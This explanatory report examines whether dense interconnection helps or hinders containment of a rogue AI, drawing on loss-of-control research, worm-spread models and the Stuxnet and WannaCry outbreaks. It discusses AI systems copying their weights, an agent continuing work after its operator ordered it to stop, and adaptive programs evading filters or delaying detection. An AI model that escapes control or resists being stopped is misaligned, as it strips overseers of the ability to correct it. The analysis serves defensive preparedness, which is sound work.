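# Does growing digital interconnection make a rogue AI system harder to contain?

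## What it means to contain a rogue AI in a connected world

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers, its users and the authorities. Containing it means stopping it from spreading or acting further, even if no one has removed it yet. Over recent decades, people have linked the world's computers more densely, moved much of their computing into the data centers of a few companies, and put software in control of machinery they used to run by hand. Whether this interconnection makes a rogue AI harder to contain matters to anyone who would have to respond to one, and to the debate over when, and into what kind of world, companies should release more capable systems.

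Growing interconnection could make a rogue AI harder or easier to contain, because a network that carries a harmful program from one company to the next also carries the warning about it and the update that stops it. Suppose the program multiplies at a steady exponential rate. If denser connections double that rate but also halve the time defenders take to respond, the outbreak is the same size when the response takes effect as it would have been before. Whether denser connections help containment therefore depends on whether they speed up the response by a larger factor than they speed up the spread. Switching off part of a network also becomes more disruptive as hospitals, shops and factories rely on it more.

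A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and the cloud consists of servers that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out from large data centers. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights onto suitable servers has a second working model, so switching off one machine may not switch off the AI. However, a large model needs specialized hardware that most machines lack.

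### Rogue AI and loss of control

Writers apply "rogue AI" to cases of very different sizes. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, deals with the largest kind, a system spread across the globe that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being or to the continuity of government. The definition above also includes much smaller cases, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that keeps working on one company's servers for an afternoon after its operator told it to stop. The small cases belong here because a global outbreak would probably begin as one.

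Loss of control is a narrower idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of research on general-purpose AI, defines it as scenarios in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The agent that overran by an afternoon was rogue, but its operator could easily stop it, so it doesn't meet this definition.

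In some cases, people can regain control of a rogue AI only by taking a step that would itself do great harm. For example, authorities might have to shut down a region's data centers for a week, which would also stop the payments, deliveries and hospital records that run there. In other cases, regaining control is impossible, either because no step would work or because nobody is still in a position to take one that would. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response framework on this distinction. Which case applies depends on the AI itself and on three things that change with interconnection: how many places the system can reach, who can cut those places off, and what else stops working when they do.

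Other definitions use different criteria. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, loss of control means that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This arguably excludes a case where a shutdown is known to work but would be ruinous, which the Safety Report's definition includes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also for RAND, leaves recovery out and defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), loss of control occurs once developers can no longer reliably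 predict or steer the system, which could happen while the off switch still works. The Safety Report's definition is the most useful for a study of containment because it is based on how difficult it is to regain control.

Control also comes in degrees. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that one group can lose control while another keeps it, and that losing control at a minor level need not mean losing it at a more important one. A developer might have no influence over a stolen copy of its model while the cloud company whose servers run the copy can still cut it off. Uuk and colleagues describe a related scheme from earlier work that grades incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. In that scheme, a severe incident is a "bounded" loss of control if somebody can interrupt it easily and a "strict"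 one if it resists interruption. Containment keeps a severe incident bounded.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: an AI system needs the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Interconnection mainly affects the environment, which the report breaks down into criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), access (the channels and resources through which it can affect the world) and permissions (what its operators have authorized it to do). An AI system with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

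How far existing systems have the capability and the propensity keeps changing. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies, covering models available up to mid-2025, and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They had only two studies on self-copying, which pointed in opposite directions. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrated a self-spreading program driven by AI agents. Containment can be studied before this is settled, because the question is what would happen if a system with the capability and the propensity got loose.

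### The stages of a response

The older "AI box" thought experiment is about whether the makers of a very capable AI could keep it from getting out at all. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates that problem from the problem of stopping such a system once it tries to do harm. Interconnection matters mostly to the second problem, and computer-security teams already have terms for it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between detecting, containing, eradicating and recovering from an incident.

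Detection requires constant monitoring of networks, machines, staff activity and outside suppliers, plus a rule for deciding when odd behavior counts as an incident. Nelson and colleagues point out that the signs may be more obvious later in an attack, when its scope may also be much larger. AI monitoring was limited when Somani and colleagues examined it in 2025. It relied on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking, and the industry had no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

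Containment is achieved through isolation, which requires someone with both the technical means to cut a connection and the authority to do so. How quickly they can act depends largely on what has been decided beforehand. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations set criteria in advance, let software quarantine an infected machine automatically, and consider authorizing their internet and cloud providers to act for them in certain kinds of incident. They also suggest weighing how long each measure can last, since some emergency workarounds have to be removed within hours. A hospital can perhaps manage without its network for a day but not for months, so containment that depends on such a cut can only be temporary.

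Eradication means removing every working copy of the program so that defenders can safely lift the containment. To do this, they need to identify nearly every affected machine and breached account, as well as the weakness that let the program in. Isolation requires less information, since defenders can disconnect a whole building without knowing which of its computers are infected. They do need to know that before reconnecting it. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search can leave an incident running on other machines indefinitely without the organization's knowledge. Gruetzemacher argues that if defenders lift the containment too early, the threat may return at nearly its old strength.

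To recover, defenders need clean backups, a sensible order for restoring services, and checks on the restored systems. When a highly sophisticated intruder has used methods that defenders only partly understand, Nelson and colleagues think they may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system. Success at one stage therefore doesn't guarantee success at the next, and defenders who isolate an outbreak within an hour may still take months to clear it up.

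### Coupling, centralization and automation

"Interconnection" lumps together three changes that need not go together and that may affect containment in different ways.

Coupling is the degree to which a change or failure in one system quickly affects others. In a supermarket whose tills fetch prices from a distant server, a broken link can stop the checkout within minutes, while a shop with printed price labels and a cash box can keep selling. Coupling is hard to measure directly, but the recovery times in the NIST guide are an indirect sign that it has grown. Nelson and colleagues write that when the previous edition came out in 2012, most incidents were narrow in scope, and response and recovery usually took a day or two. By 2025, recovery often took weeks or months, which they attribute to the breadth, complexity and dynamic nature of the incidents. Better attackers may account for part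 of that change, so recovery time is at most a rough measure of coupling.

Centralization is the concentration of computing, traffic or software supply in a few organizations. When thousands of unrelated businesses keep their records with one online provider, or install updates from the same software vendor, a break-in at that company can reach all of them. The obvious measure is the largest suppliers' market share, which can rise without customers becoming more closely linked to each other.

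Automation is the handing over of work from people to machines and software. In a warehouse where robots fetch the goods, for example, the remaining staff may no longer know where anything is. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in use worldwide rose 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, and that factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. The count does not cover how many of those robots connect to an outside network, or whether anyone could still do their work. Office work is moving the same way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, compared with 30% the previous December. Such use can lead to entrenchment, where a service depends on a system so heavily that people cannot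 do without it.

Any one of these three changes can occur without the others, so a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other two. A factory full of robots with no link to the outside world is highly automated but barely coupled to anything. A hundred small banks that settle payments with one another every second are tightly coupled, but no firm among them is dominant. Two rival power companies that buy control software from the same supplier share a point of failure even if no cable connects their grids.

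### The two opposing hypotheses

On one view, interconnection makes a rogue AI harder to contain because each new link gives it another place to go and defenders another place to search. Links also shorten the time between infections, so an outbreak may outrun human decisions. Centralization can make this worse, since an AI that gets inside a widely used supplier has a path to all its customers. Automation puts physical equipment within reach of software and removes the people who could have done the job by hand. Shutting down affected systems therefore becomes more disruptive, and officials will hesitate while the AI keeps spreading. On this view, a loosely connected world had gaps that limited spread without anyone having to plan or pay for them.

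The opposing case is that interconnection favors the defenders, who are many and can coordinate openly. The first company to notice an outbreak can warn thousands of others within minutes. Engineers can repair connected machines remotely overnight, whereas a disconnected machine needs a visit from a technician and may stay vulnerable for years. Concentrated computing also creates control points, which are places or organizations from which somebody can cut off or change many connected systems at once. If a rogue AI needs powerful hardware and a handful of companies own most of it, those companies can deny it access. On this view, the machines that are hard to deal with are the scattered, unwatched ones that no central operator can reach.

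Both hypotheses can be right about different stages of containment. A dense network run by a few firms might be quick to isolate but very slow to clean. Both can also be right about the same control point, which is an asset while defenders hold it but a serious liability if the rogue AI takes it first. Where the hypotheses conflict, they differ largely over quantities that investigators can observe in past incidents, such as reaction time (from the start of an outbreak until a countermeasure takes effect) and coverage (the share of machines or connections the countermeasure reaches). Investigators also have to weigh the damage done by the shutdown itself.

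### Malware as the nearest record

No rogue AI has yet spread across the world and forced governments to remove it, so much of the evidence has to come from the closest parallel, malware, which is software written to do harm. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled by a common operator, often used to flood a website with traffic until it fails. Both involve software running on machines whose owners never agreed to it, and defenders have had to detect, isolate and remove that software quickly. Records of such outbreaks go back decades.

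The comparison with AI still needs testing, and the differences do not all support the same conclusion. Traditional worms such as WannaCry relied on weaknesses chosen in advance, so defenders could stop the spread by installing updates that closed them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built adapts its approach to each machine, so a single update might not stop it. It also ran on openly downloadable models, so no AI company could have ended the outbreak by refusing service. Somani and colleagues likewise consider firewalls, malware detection and other standard tools essential but possibly insufficient against an out-of-control AI.

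A rogue AI's size could make it easier to contain than a worm. A worm is typically a small file that almost any computer can run, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them takes time and leaves traces. But people might be more reluctant to remove a rogue AI. Hardly anyone objects when engineers delete a worm, but a rogue AI might be a copy of a system that a business, or a whole industry, relies on every day. Past worm outbreaks are therefore a better guide to the network and its defenders, such as how quickly companies install a patch or what a day offline costs them, than to how a capable AI would behave once people tried to remove it.

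## What models of spreading say about connection and quarantine

Computer worms spread much as infectious diseases do, so epidemiologists' equations can also show how fast defenders have to act against a worm. The usual test case is Code-Red, which began spreading on July 19, 2001 through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) worked out what any system for containing such a worm would have to achieve, but not how to build one.

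### The infection model

Suppose that N machines have the flaw and that the worm has already infected a share i of them. Every infected machine sends out r probes a second, each to an address picked at random from the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) that the internet's address system allowed. A probe reaches a machine with the flaw with probability N/2^32, so each infected machine makes

β = rN/2^32

such contacts a second. Some of them are wasted on machines that already have the worm. Only the share 1 − i is still healthy, so the infected share grows at the rate

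di/dt = βi(1 − i).

At first i is tiny and 1 − i is close to one, so growth is exponential. Later the worm has fewer healthy machines left to infect, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

For Code-Red, Moore and colleagues used N = 360,000 and r = 10, which makes β about 0.00084 per second. An infected machine takes 1/β on average, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes, and a worm that starts from one machine reaches half of the vulnerable ones in a little over four hours. The equation somewhat overestimates the speed of the spread. Its peak is about 4,500 new infections a minute, while the real Code-Red reached about 2,000.

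Interconnection can raise both N and r. If a second group of 360,000 machines with the same flaw goes online, N doubles and the time to the first victim falls from 20 minutes to 10. Faster lines also shorten that time, because they raise r by letting each machine send more probes. But N counts only machines that the worm can both reach and infect, so it excludes vulnerable machines that are offline and connected machines that run other software. The danger therefore comes from connection combined with uniform software. Moore and colleagues likewise blame a relatively homogeneous software base together with high-bandwidth connections.

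### Blocking by address and blocking by content

Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of stopping the worm's traffic. In address blacklisting, defenders circulate a list of infected machines, and other machines ignore whatever those machines send. In content filtering, defenders circulate a signature, a string of data that identifies the worm, and machines drop any message that contains it. The researchers first assumed, generously, that all healthy machines take part and receive the list or signature at the same time. They counted a defense as completely effective if, in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

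Blacklisting met this standard only when the reaction time was under 20 minutes, which is the time an infected machine needs to find its first victim. At a reaction time of two hours, the worm infected practically all the vulnerable machines within the day. The threshold matches the time to the first victim because, if defenders block each infected machine R seconds after its infection, it has time to infect βR others on average. The outbreak dies out when βR is below one, since each generation of infections is smaller than the last, and grows when βR is above one, even though defenders eventually block every infected machine. If twice as many vulnerable machines were online, β would double and defenders would have 10 minutes instead of 20.

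Content filtering gave defenders about two hours, six times as long, because a single signature stops every copy of the worm, including those not yet found. The worm spreads freely until the filters come on and then stops. According to the equation, an average outbreak takes 163 minutes to infect 1% of 360,000 machines and 88 minutes to infect 1% of 720,000. The simulated limit is shorter than 163 minutes because defenders also have to allow for worms that happen to hit several victims in their first few minutes and keep that lead. After four hours, the average simulated outbreak had reached 55% of the vulnerable machines, but a planner had to allow for 80% to cover 95 outbreaks out of 100.

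Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. Against a worm that sends 100 probes a second, ten times Code-Red's rate, they had to start blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes to hold the infection to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. People are much slower than that. During the Code-Red outbreak, it took sixteen days for most owners to remove the flaw from their machines, and thousands still hadn't done so after six weeks. Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and filtering would have to be automatic, with slower repairs following once the spread had stopped.

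### How much of the network has to take part

In practice, only some networks would install filters. To test this more realistic case, Moore and colleagues used the internet's routing table from the day of the outbreak, which listed 11,582 separately run networks, such as those of universities, companies and internet providers. They placed about 339,000 of the machines that Code-Red had infected in these networks, worked out the shortest routes between them, and had different groups of networks start content filtering after two hours.

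Filters at the edges of customer networks contained the worm poorly. Even with 75% of those networks filtering, it reached more than 25% of the vulnerable machines within a day, about the share of networks without filters. Filters at the big carriers worked much better because those carriers also handle other networks' traffic. The 10 largest networks lay on about 90% of paths between vulnerable machines. When the 20 largest filtered, the worm reached only a minority of those machines, and when the 40 largest did, fewer than 5%.

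This is good evidence for the view that centralization helps defenders. In one simulation, filtering by more than 5,000 customer networks contained the worm less well than filtering by the 100 largest carriers. Forty companies can agree on a procedure in advance and test it every year, which is hardly possible for thousands of organizations that don't know one another. The routing table dates from 2001, though, so ten networks may no longer carry 90% of the paths.

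Against a faster worm, sending 100 probes a second, filtering by the 100 largest networks could not reliably keep the infection below 18%, however quickly they reacted. The filters missed 0.3% of the paths between networks and 1.1% of the paths between individual machines. A rough calculation shows why such a small gap matters. If only 1.1% of paths were open and these were spread evenly, Code-Red would double about once a day, and a worm ten times as fast would double about eleven times a day. In reality the open paths are spread unevenly, and some join machines inside the same network, where the worm can keep spreading without passing through a carrier's filter. Defenders who have already cut their reaction time to a few seconds gain nothing from cutting it further, and have to close the remaining paths instead.

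### Hubs and the epidemic threshold

The infection model treats every vulnerable machine as equally easy to reach. This assumption fits a worm that picks addresses at random, but many viruses travel along existing links, such as e-mail contacts. Some machines have far more links than others. An office mail server may exchange files with thousands of computers, and a home laptop with three or four. In *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied how this inequality changes an outbreak.

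In their model, users clean infected machines after a while, but a cleaned machine can catch the same virus again. The spreading rate λ is the rate at which the virus crosses a link from an infected machine to a healthy one, divided by the rate at which users clean machines. If a virus takes ten days on average to cross a link and users take five days to clean a machine, λ is 0.5. The epidemic threshold is the value of λ below which every outbreak dies out. Faster cleaning lowers λ. If λ falls below the threshold, defenders don't have to find every copy, because the remaining copies disappear faster than they reproduce.

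If every machine has the same number of links, k, the threshold is 1/k. For unequal networks, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, derived a more general formula in 2002:

λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links per machine (the mean degree) and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared number. The square appears because well-connected machines, or hubs, matter twice over. A machine with 200 links is a hundred times as likely to sit at the end of a randomly chosen link as a machine with 2, so it tends to catch the virus early. Once infected, it also has a hundred times as many links along which to pass the virus on.

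The table compares a network in which every machine has 4 links with one in which 99% of the machines have 2 links and 1%, the hubs, have 200. The last row shows the second network after defenders have made its hubs immune.

| Network | Mean links, ⟨k⟩ | Mean squared links, ⟨k²⟩ | Threshold, λ_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every machine has 4 links | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 99% have 2 links, 1% have 200 | 3.98 | 404 | about 0.01 |
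| Unequal network with its hubs immune | about 1 | about 1.5 | about 0.67 |

Machines in the first two networks average about four links each, yet a virus can persist in the unequal one at a twenty-fifth of the spreading rate it needs in the other. The average number of connections is therefore a poor guide to how easily something can spread, because a few new hubs can matter more than many ordinary links.

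Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani mainly studied scale-free networks, where the share of machines with k links falls off roughly as k^(−γ). For γ between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so in an infinitely large network the threshold is zero and any virus can persist, however slowly it spreads.

They arrived at this result while trying to explain a puzzling pattern in records of 814 real viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most viruses vanished within two months, but the surviving strains had a characteristic lifetime of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, even though antivirus software was usually on sale within days or weeks. These persistent viruses also infected very few computers, typically one in a thousand or fewer. In a network of equally connected machines, a virus that lasts so long should also be common, unless its spreading rate is just above the threshold. In a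 scale-free network, a virus can be both long-lived and rare. With an average of six links per machine and a spreading rate of 0.05, the approximate formula in the 2001 paper gives a steady infected share of about 0.25%. Defenders might well consider such an outbreak contained even though the virus was still circulating.

Defenders can also target the hubs. Suppose the spreading rate λ is 0.5 and defenders can make machines immune, for example by patching them. If they choose machines at random, they have to protect half of them in the network where every machine has 4 links, and about 98% in the unequal network. But protecting only the hubs, which are 1% of the machines, removes about half of all link ends in the unequal network. The ordinary machines then keep about one working link each on average, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and the virus dies out. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani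 found the same pattern in a simulated scale-free network with a spreading rate of 0.25. Protecting roughly the best-connected 16% of machines eliminated the virus, while random protection failed until it covered practically all of them. They suspect that ordinary antivirus software works like random protection, because each user decides whether to install and update it.

Real networks are finite, and no machine has infinitely many links, so the real threshold is above zero, but it can still be very low. In networks with γ near 2.5, about the value Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani give for the internet, and a ceiling of between 100 and 1,000 links per machine, the threshold was about a tenth of that in a network with the same average number of links spread evenly across machines. The threshold falls further as the ceiling rises, so it gradually becomes easier for slow infections to spread as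 a network grows and its largest hubs gain links.

The benefit of protecting hubs also depends on whether infected machines with more links spread the infection faster. In *Immunization of Susceptible-Infected Model on Scale-Free networks*, where machines never recover, immunizing the best-connected 0.1% slowed the spread markedly. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* changed one assumption, making every infected machine pass on the infection at the same rate however many links it has, and the benefit was much weaker. Code-Red is closer to this second model, because an infected machine sent ten probes a second whether or not it was a hub. The large carriers in *Internet Quarantine* were useful because traffic between other machines had to cross their equipment. A defender therefore has to know whether a hub spreads the infection itself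 and needs patching, or merely carries the traffic and needs a filter.

### Failures that pass between networks

Containing an outbreak usually involves switching something off, and other systems may depend on it. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each power station is paired with a communication node, and if either fails, so does the other. A station or node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network. One failed power station can therefore take down a communication node and cut off several others, whose power stations then fail too. The failures spread back and forth between the two networks until nothing more fails.

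According to a 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues, two interdependent, randomly linked networks with an average of ⟨k⟩ links per node hold together only if the share of nodes that survive the initial failure is above 2.4554/⟨k⟩. For a single network, the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, but an interdependent pair can lose only about 39%. The main cluster of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, which would warn an engineer monitoring it. In the pair, the working cluster still contains about 31% of all nodes at the critical point, and a slightly larger initial failure destroys it completely, so an engineer might not see the collapse coming.

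A single network with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes withstands random failures well, because most failures hit nodes whose loss has little effect. Hubs don't provide this protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a node with only two links in the other, and it fails whenever that node does.

Later work has qualified these results considerably. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) confirmed the sudden collapse for randomly linked networks but not for lattices, grids in which nodes connect only to their neighbors. Two coupled lattices broke down gradually, and even a little less sharply than a single one. Since roads, cables and power lines also run mostly between nearby places, Son and colleagues thought that real networks might behave more like lattices.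 *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that coupled lattices collapse abruptly if even a small share of their nodes depend on each other. The results probably differ because of the distance between the nodes that depend on each other. Son and colleagues placed these nodes at the same spot in both lattices, whereas nodes that depend on distant ones can spread a local failure across the whole network.

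*Interdependent networks* (2010) found that the collapse becomes gradual when fewer nodes depend on a partner. *Percolation in real interdependent networks* (2015) found that this also happens when the two networks share most of their links, and it found such a shared core in real systems. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) studied overloads, which can spread from one network to another. It found that a few connections between networks protect each of them, because a neighbor can absorb the excess load. With too many connections, each network receives more of its neighbors' overloads, and its own largest cascades become more frequent.

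A more basic objection is that these models include the harm a connection can do but leave out its uses. Engineers link a power grid to a communication network so that operators can see an overload and relieve it before it spreads. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) added this function to a simulation of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and realistic flows of electricity, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They tried three designs. When communication nodes had perfectly reliable backup power, the grid became steadily more robust as more of it was connected. It also did so, but less, when the backup sometimes failed. Connection made the grid more fragile only in the worst design, where a generator tripped as soon as its communication node failed. Korkali and colleagues regard that design as far from industry standards.

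The disagreement extends to the Italian blackout of September 28, 2003, which Buldyrev and colleagues used as their main illustration. It affected more than 56 million people, and the immediate trigger was a fault in the Swiss transmission system, according to an accident analysis by Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow. Buldyrev and colleagues describe power failures that knocked out internet nodes, which then knocked out more power stations. Korkali and colleagues point to reports that communication failures made it harder to restore power, which prolonged the blackout without spreading it.

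Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, take the same view of the Italian case and argue that it is typical. After more than a decade of research on interdependent networks, they found little convincing evidence of failures spreading back and forth between real networks. In records of over 5 million American power outages from 2019, however, they found that damage to one network slows the repair of another. When Tropical Storm Imelda flooded roads around Houston, repair crews fixed more than 95% of the outages over 30 kilometers from a flooded road within ten hours. Within 5 kilometers of a flooded road, 40% of the outages were still unrepaired after ten hours. A general shortage of crews can't explain the difference, because outages farther away were repaired at the usual speed during the same storm.

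Their own model does include a different kind of total collapse, in which two networks can get stuck after a large enough shock because each needs the other to restart. If the evidence from power grids carries over to computing, defenders who shut down a large part of the network should worry less about an instant chain of failures than about restarting it. The technicians who clean infected machines need telephones, electricity and a way to log in, and the shutdown may have cut those off.

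### What the models assume

Most of the models above assume that contact is random. A Code-Red probe reached a vulnerable machine only about once in 12,000 tries, and defenders had their 20 minutes largely because of those misses. A program that knows where the suitable machines are wastes far fewer attempts. Moore and colleagues cite rough estimates that worms with prepared target lists could spread as widely as Code-Red within minutes. A rogue AI that can search for information might have a similar advantage, although it would also have fewer machines to spread to. If it needs a server with specialized chips, N is the number of such servers it can break into, and the time needed to copy its weights limits how quickly each copy can produce the next.

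The models also describe a program that stays the same as it spreads. One signature stops every copy of Code-Red because all the copies are alike. If each copy looked different, defenders would need a new signature for each one. Moore and colleagues note that in that extreme case, content filtering would be no better than blacklisting. The time limit for responding to a worm as fast as Code-Red would drop from about two hours to 20 minutes. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built is a step in that direction. Defenders may still be able to block something all the copies share, such as the model they run on or the kind of hardware they need.

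Finally, nothing in these models adapts. The worm keeps probing at the same rate after filtering starts, the hubs stay the same, and users who have cleaned their machines are no more careful than before. Real defenders learn, and they can disconnect machines that no filter covers. An intelligent adversary can also adapt, and could look for paths the filters miss or try to delay its detection. Reaction time in *Internet Quarantine* starts at infection, so it includes the time defenders take to notice. A program that infects one new machine a day spreads about 70 times more slowly than Code-Red, but if nobody notices an infected machine for two weeks, βR is 14, well above the value of one at which blacklisting starts to fail.

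## How Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya spread and were stopped

Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya are three of the best-documented worms since Code-Red, and each spread through a different kind of connection. Stuxnet used local networks and USB sticks, WannaCry used the open internet, and NotPetya arrived in a software update and then spread inside company networks. WannaCry was the most like Code-Red because its copies also probed internet addresses at random, while the other two followed existing links between particular machines and organizations.

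### Stuxnet and the air gap

Stuxnet's makers wanted to sabotage a specific industrial control system, probably in Iran. Engineers often program such systems from air-gapped Windows computers, which have no network link to the outside. The security company Symantec wrote in its 2011 report, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, that someone, perhaps an unwitting contractor, may have brought the worm in on a removable drive.

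For at least a year, no security company recognized Stuxnet as a new threat. The oldest sample in Symantec's analysis dates from June 2009, and researchers later found an earlier version that someone had submitted to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007. The security company VirusBlokAda first reported the worm on June 17, 2010, and other companies responded within weeks. Stuxnet carried stolen digital signatures that made it look like a trusted manufacturer's product. Verisign, which vouches for such signatures, revoked them on July 16 and July 22. On August 2, Microsoft fixed the flaw that let the worm spread from removable drives. Symantec thinks the attackers had probably completed their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm.

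By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 machines infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen traffic from more than 155 countries. Each copy of the worm kept a record of the machines it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Those 12,000 infections were spread over 1,800 network domains, even though the worm could only copy itself locally. Symantec concludes that the worm escaped through the targets' work with partner organizations. A visiting engineer's laptop or a borrowed USB stick can carry a worm between networks that have no direct connection.

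Stuxnet did not harm most of the machines it infected, because it altered industrial equipment only where it found the configuration its makers were targeting. On ordinary office computers, it only copied itself. Its makers also gave it an expiry date, and the versions that spread in 2009 and 2010 stopped infecting new machines on June 24, 2012. Patches alone might never have ended the outbreak. Symantec expected worms of this kind to keep circulating among computers whose owners don't update them. Encyclopedia.pub mentions an Iranian news report of a new Stuxnet attack in December 2012, but this would have been after the expiry date, so the report may concern other malware.

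The air gap did restrict the attackers. The computer they most wanted to reach probably couldn't receive orders from outside, so they had to put everything needed for the sabotage in the worm itself. This restriction would matter more for a large AI model, because a drive can carry the weights across a gap but not the specialized hardware to run them.

Isolation also made the worm harder for defenders to track. Symantec counted infections by monitoring traffic to the servers that controlled Stuxnet, so it missed every infected machine that had no route to the internet. On August 22, 2010, reports of new infections from Iran stopped. Symantec thought this was probably because Iran had blocked traffic to those servers, rather than because the worm had stopped spreading. The block cut the attackers off from the infected machines, but it also kept outside researchers from following the outbreak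 in Iran, where it was worst.

### WannaCry and the accidental kill switch

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. On May 12, 2017, it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. These figures come from *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, on how the attack affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, in March, and NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent hospitals alerts about it on March 17 and April 28.

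The outbreak slowed the same day because Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, registered a web address. He described what happened in a post the next day, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). At about 2:30 p.m., he found reports of hospital systems failing across the country and ran a copy of the worm on a test machine. It tried to contact a domain that nobody owned, so he registered it. He had registered several thousand such domains over the previous year, mainly to set up sinkholes, which are servers to which defenders redirect infected machines so that they can count and warn the victims.

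Registering the domain had stopped the worm, but he didn't know it yet. WannaCry tried to connect to the domain, and if it succeeded, it shut down without encrypting anything. At about 6:30 p.m. a colleague mistakenly told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. He then ran the worm himself and found that it encrypted his machine only when he blocked the connection to the domain.

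Records of earlier attempts to contact the domain suggest that the attack began at about 9 a.m. British time. The reaction time was therefore between five and a half and nine and a half hours, far longer than the limit of about two hours for filtering Code-Red.

WannaCry's kill switch was part of the attackers' own program, and it was discovered by luck. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) qualifies this slightly, because researchers register suspicious domains so often that somebody was bound to claim this one eventually. Unusually, registering this domain stopped the worm, whereas most such domains only help researchers measure an outbreak. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows for certain why the program checked the domain. The check may have been a deliberate kill switch, but MalwareTech suspects it was a clumsy attempt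 to detect researchers' test machines. Either way, the attackers could have left it out, and no defender could have planned on finding it.

MalwareTech also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. By May 15, a variant with a different domain was circulating. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered that domain too and saw about one connection a second. In late June, MalwareTech's *Petya Ransomware Attack* (2017) noted that the original WannaCry worm was still spreading but that the kill switch kept it from activating. *Petya, Dead but Still Dancing* (2017), from Kryptos Logic, where Hutchins worked, reports well over 10 to 15 million thwarted infection attempts by then, apparently by WannaCry.

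Defenders had therefore contained WannaCry without eradicating it, and containment depended on somebody keeping a web address online. That was uncertain even on the first day, when MalwareTech's servers came close to their maximum load, partly because a large botnet he had redirected the week before was using bandwidth. He also needed help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to make sure nobody mistook his servers for the criminals' and shut them down.

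### What disconnecting cost the health service

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 did not report an infection, though some later turned out to have a few infected devices. Some had turned off their email and other systems as a precaution, or had disconnected from the broadband network that joins all NHS sites in England. Others couldn't open records they shared with an infected trust that had shut down its systems. Disconnection and shared systems therefore disrupted more trusts than the worm's encryption did, although infected trusts were probably hit harder.

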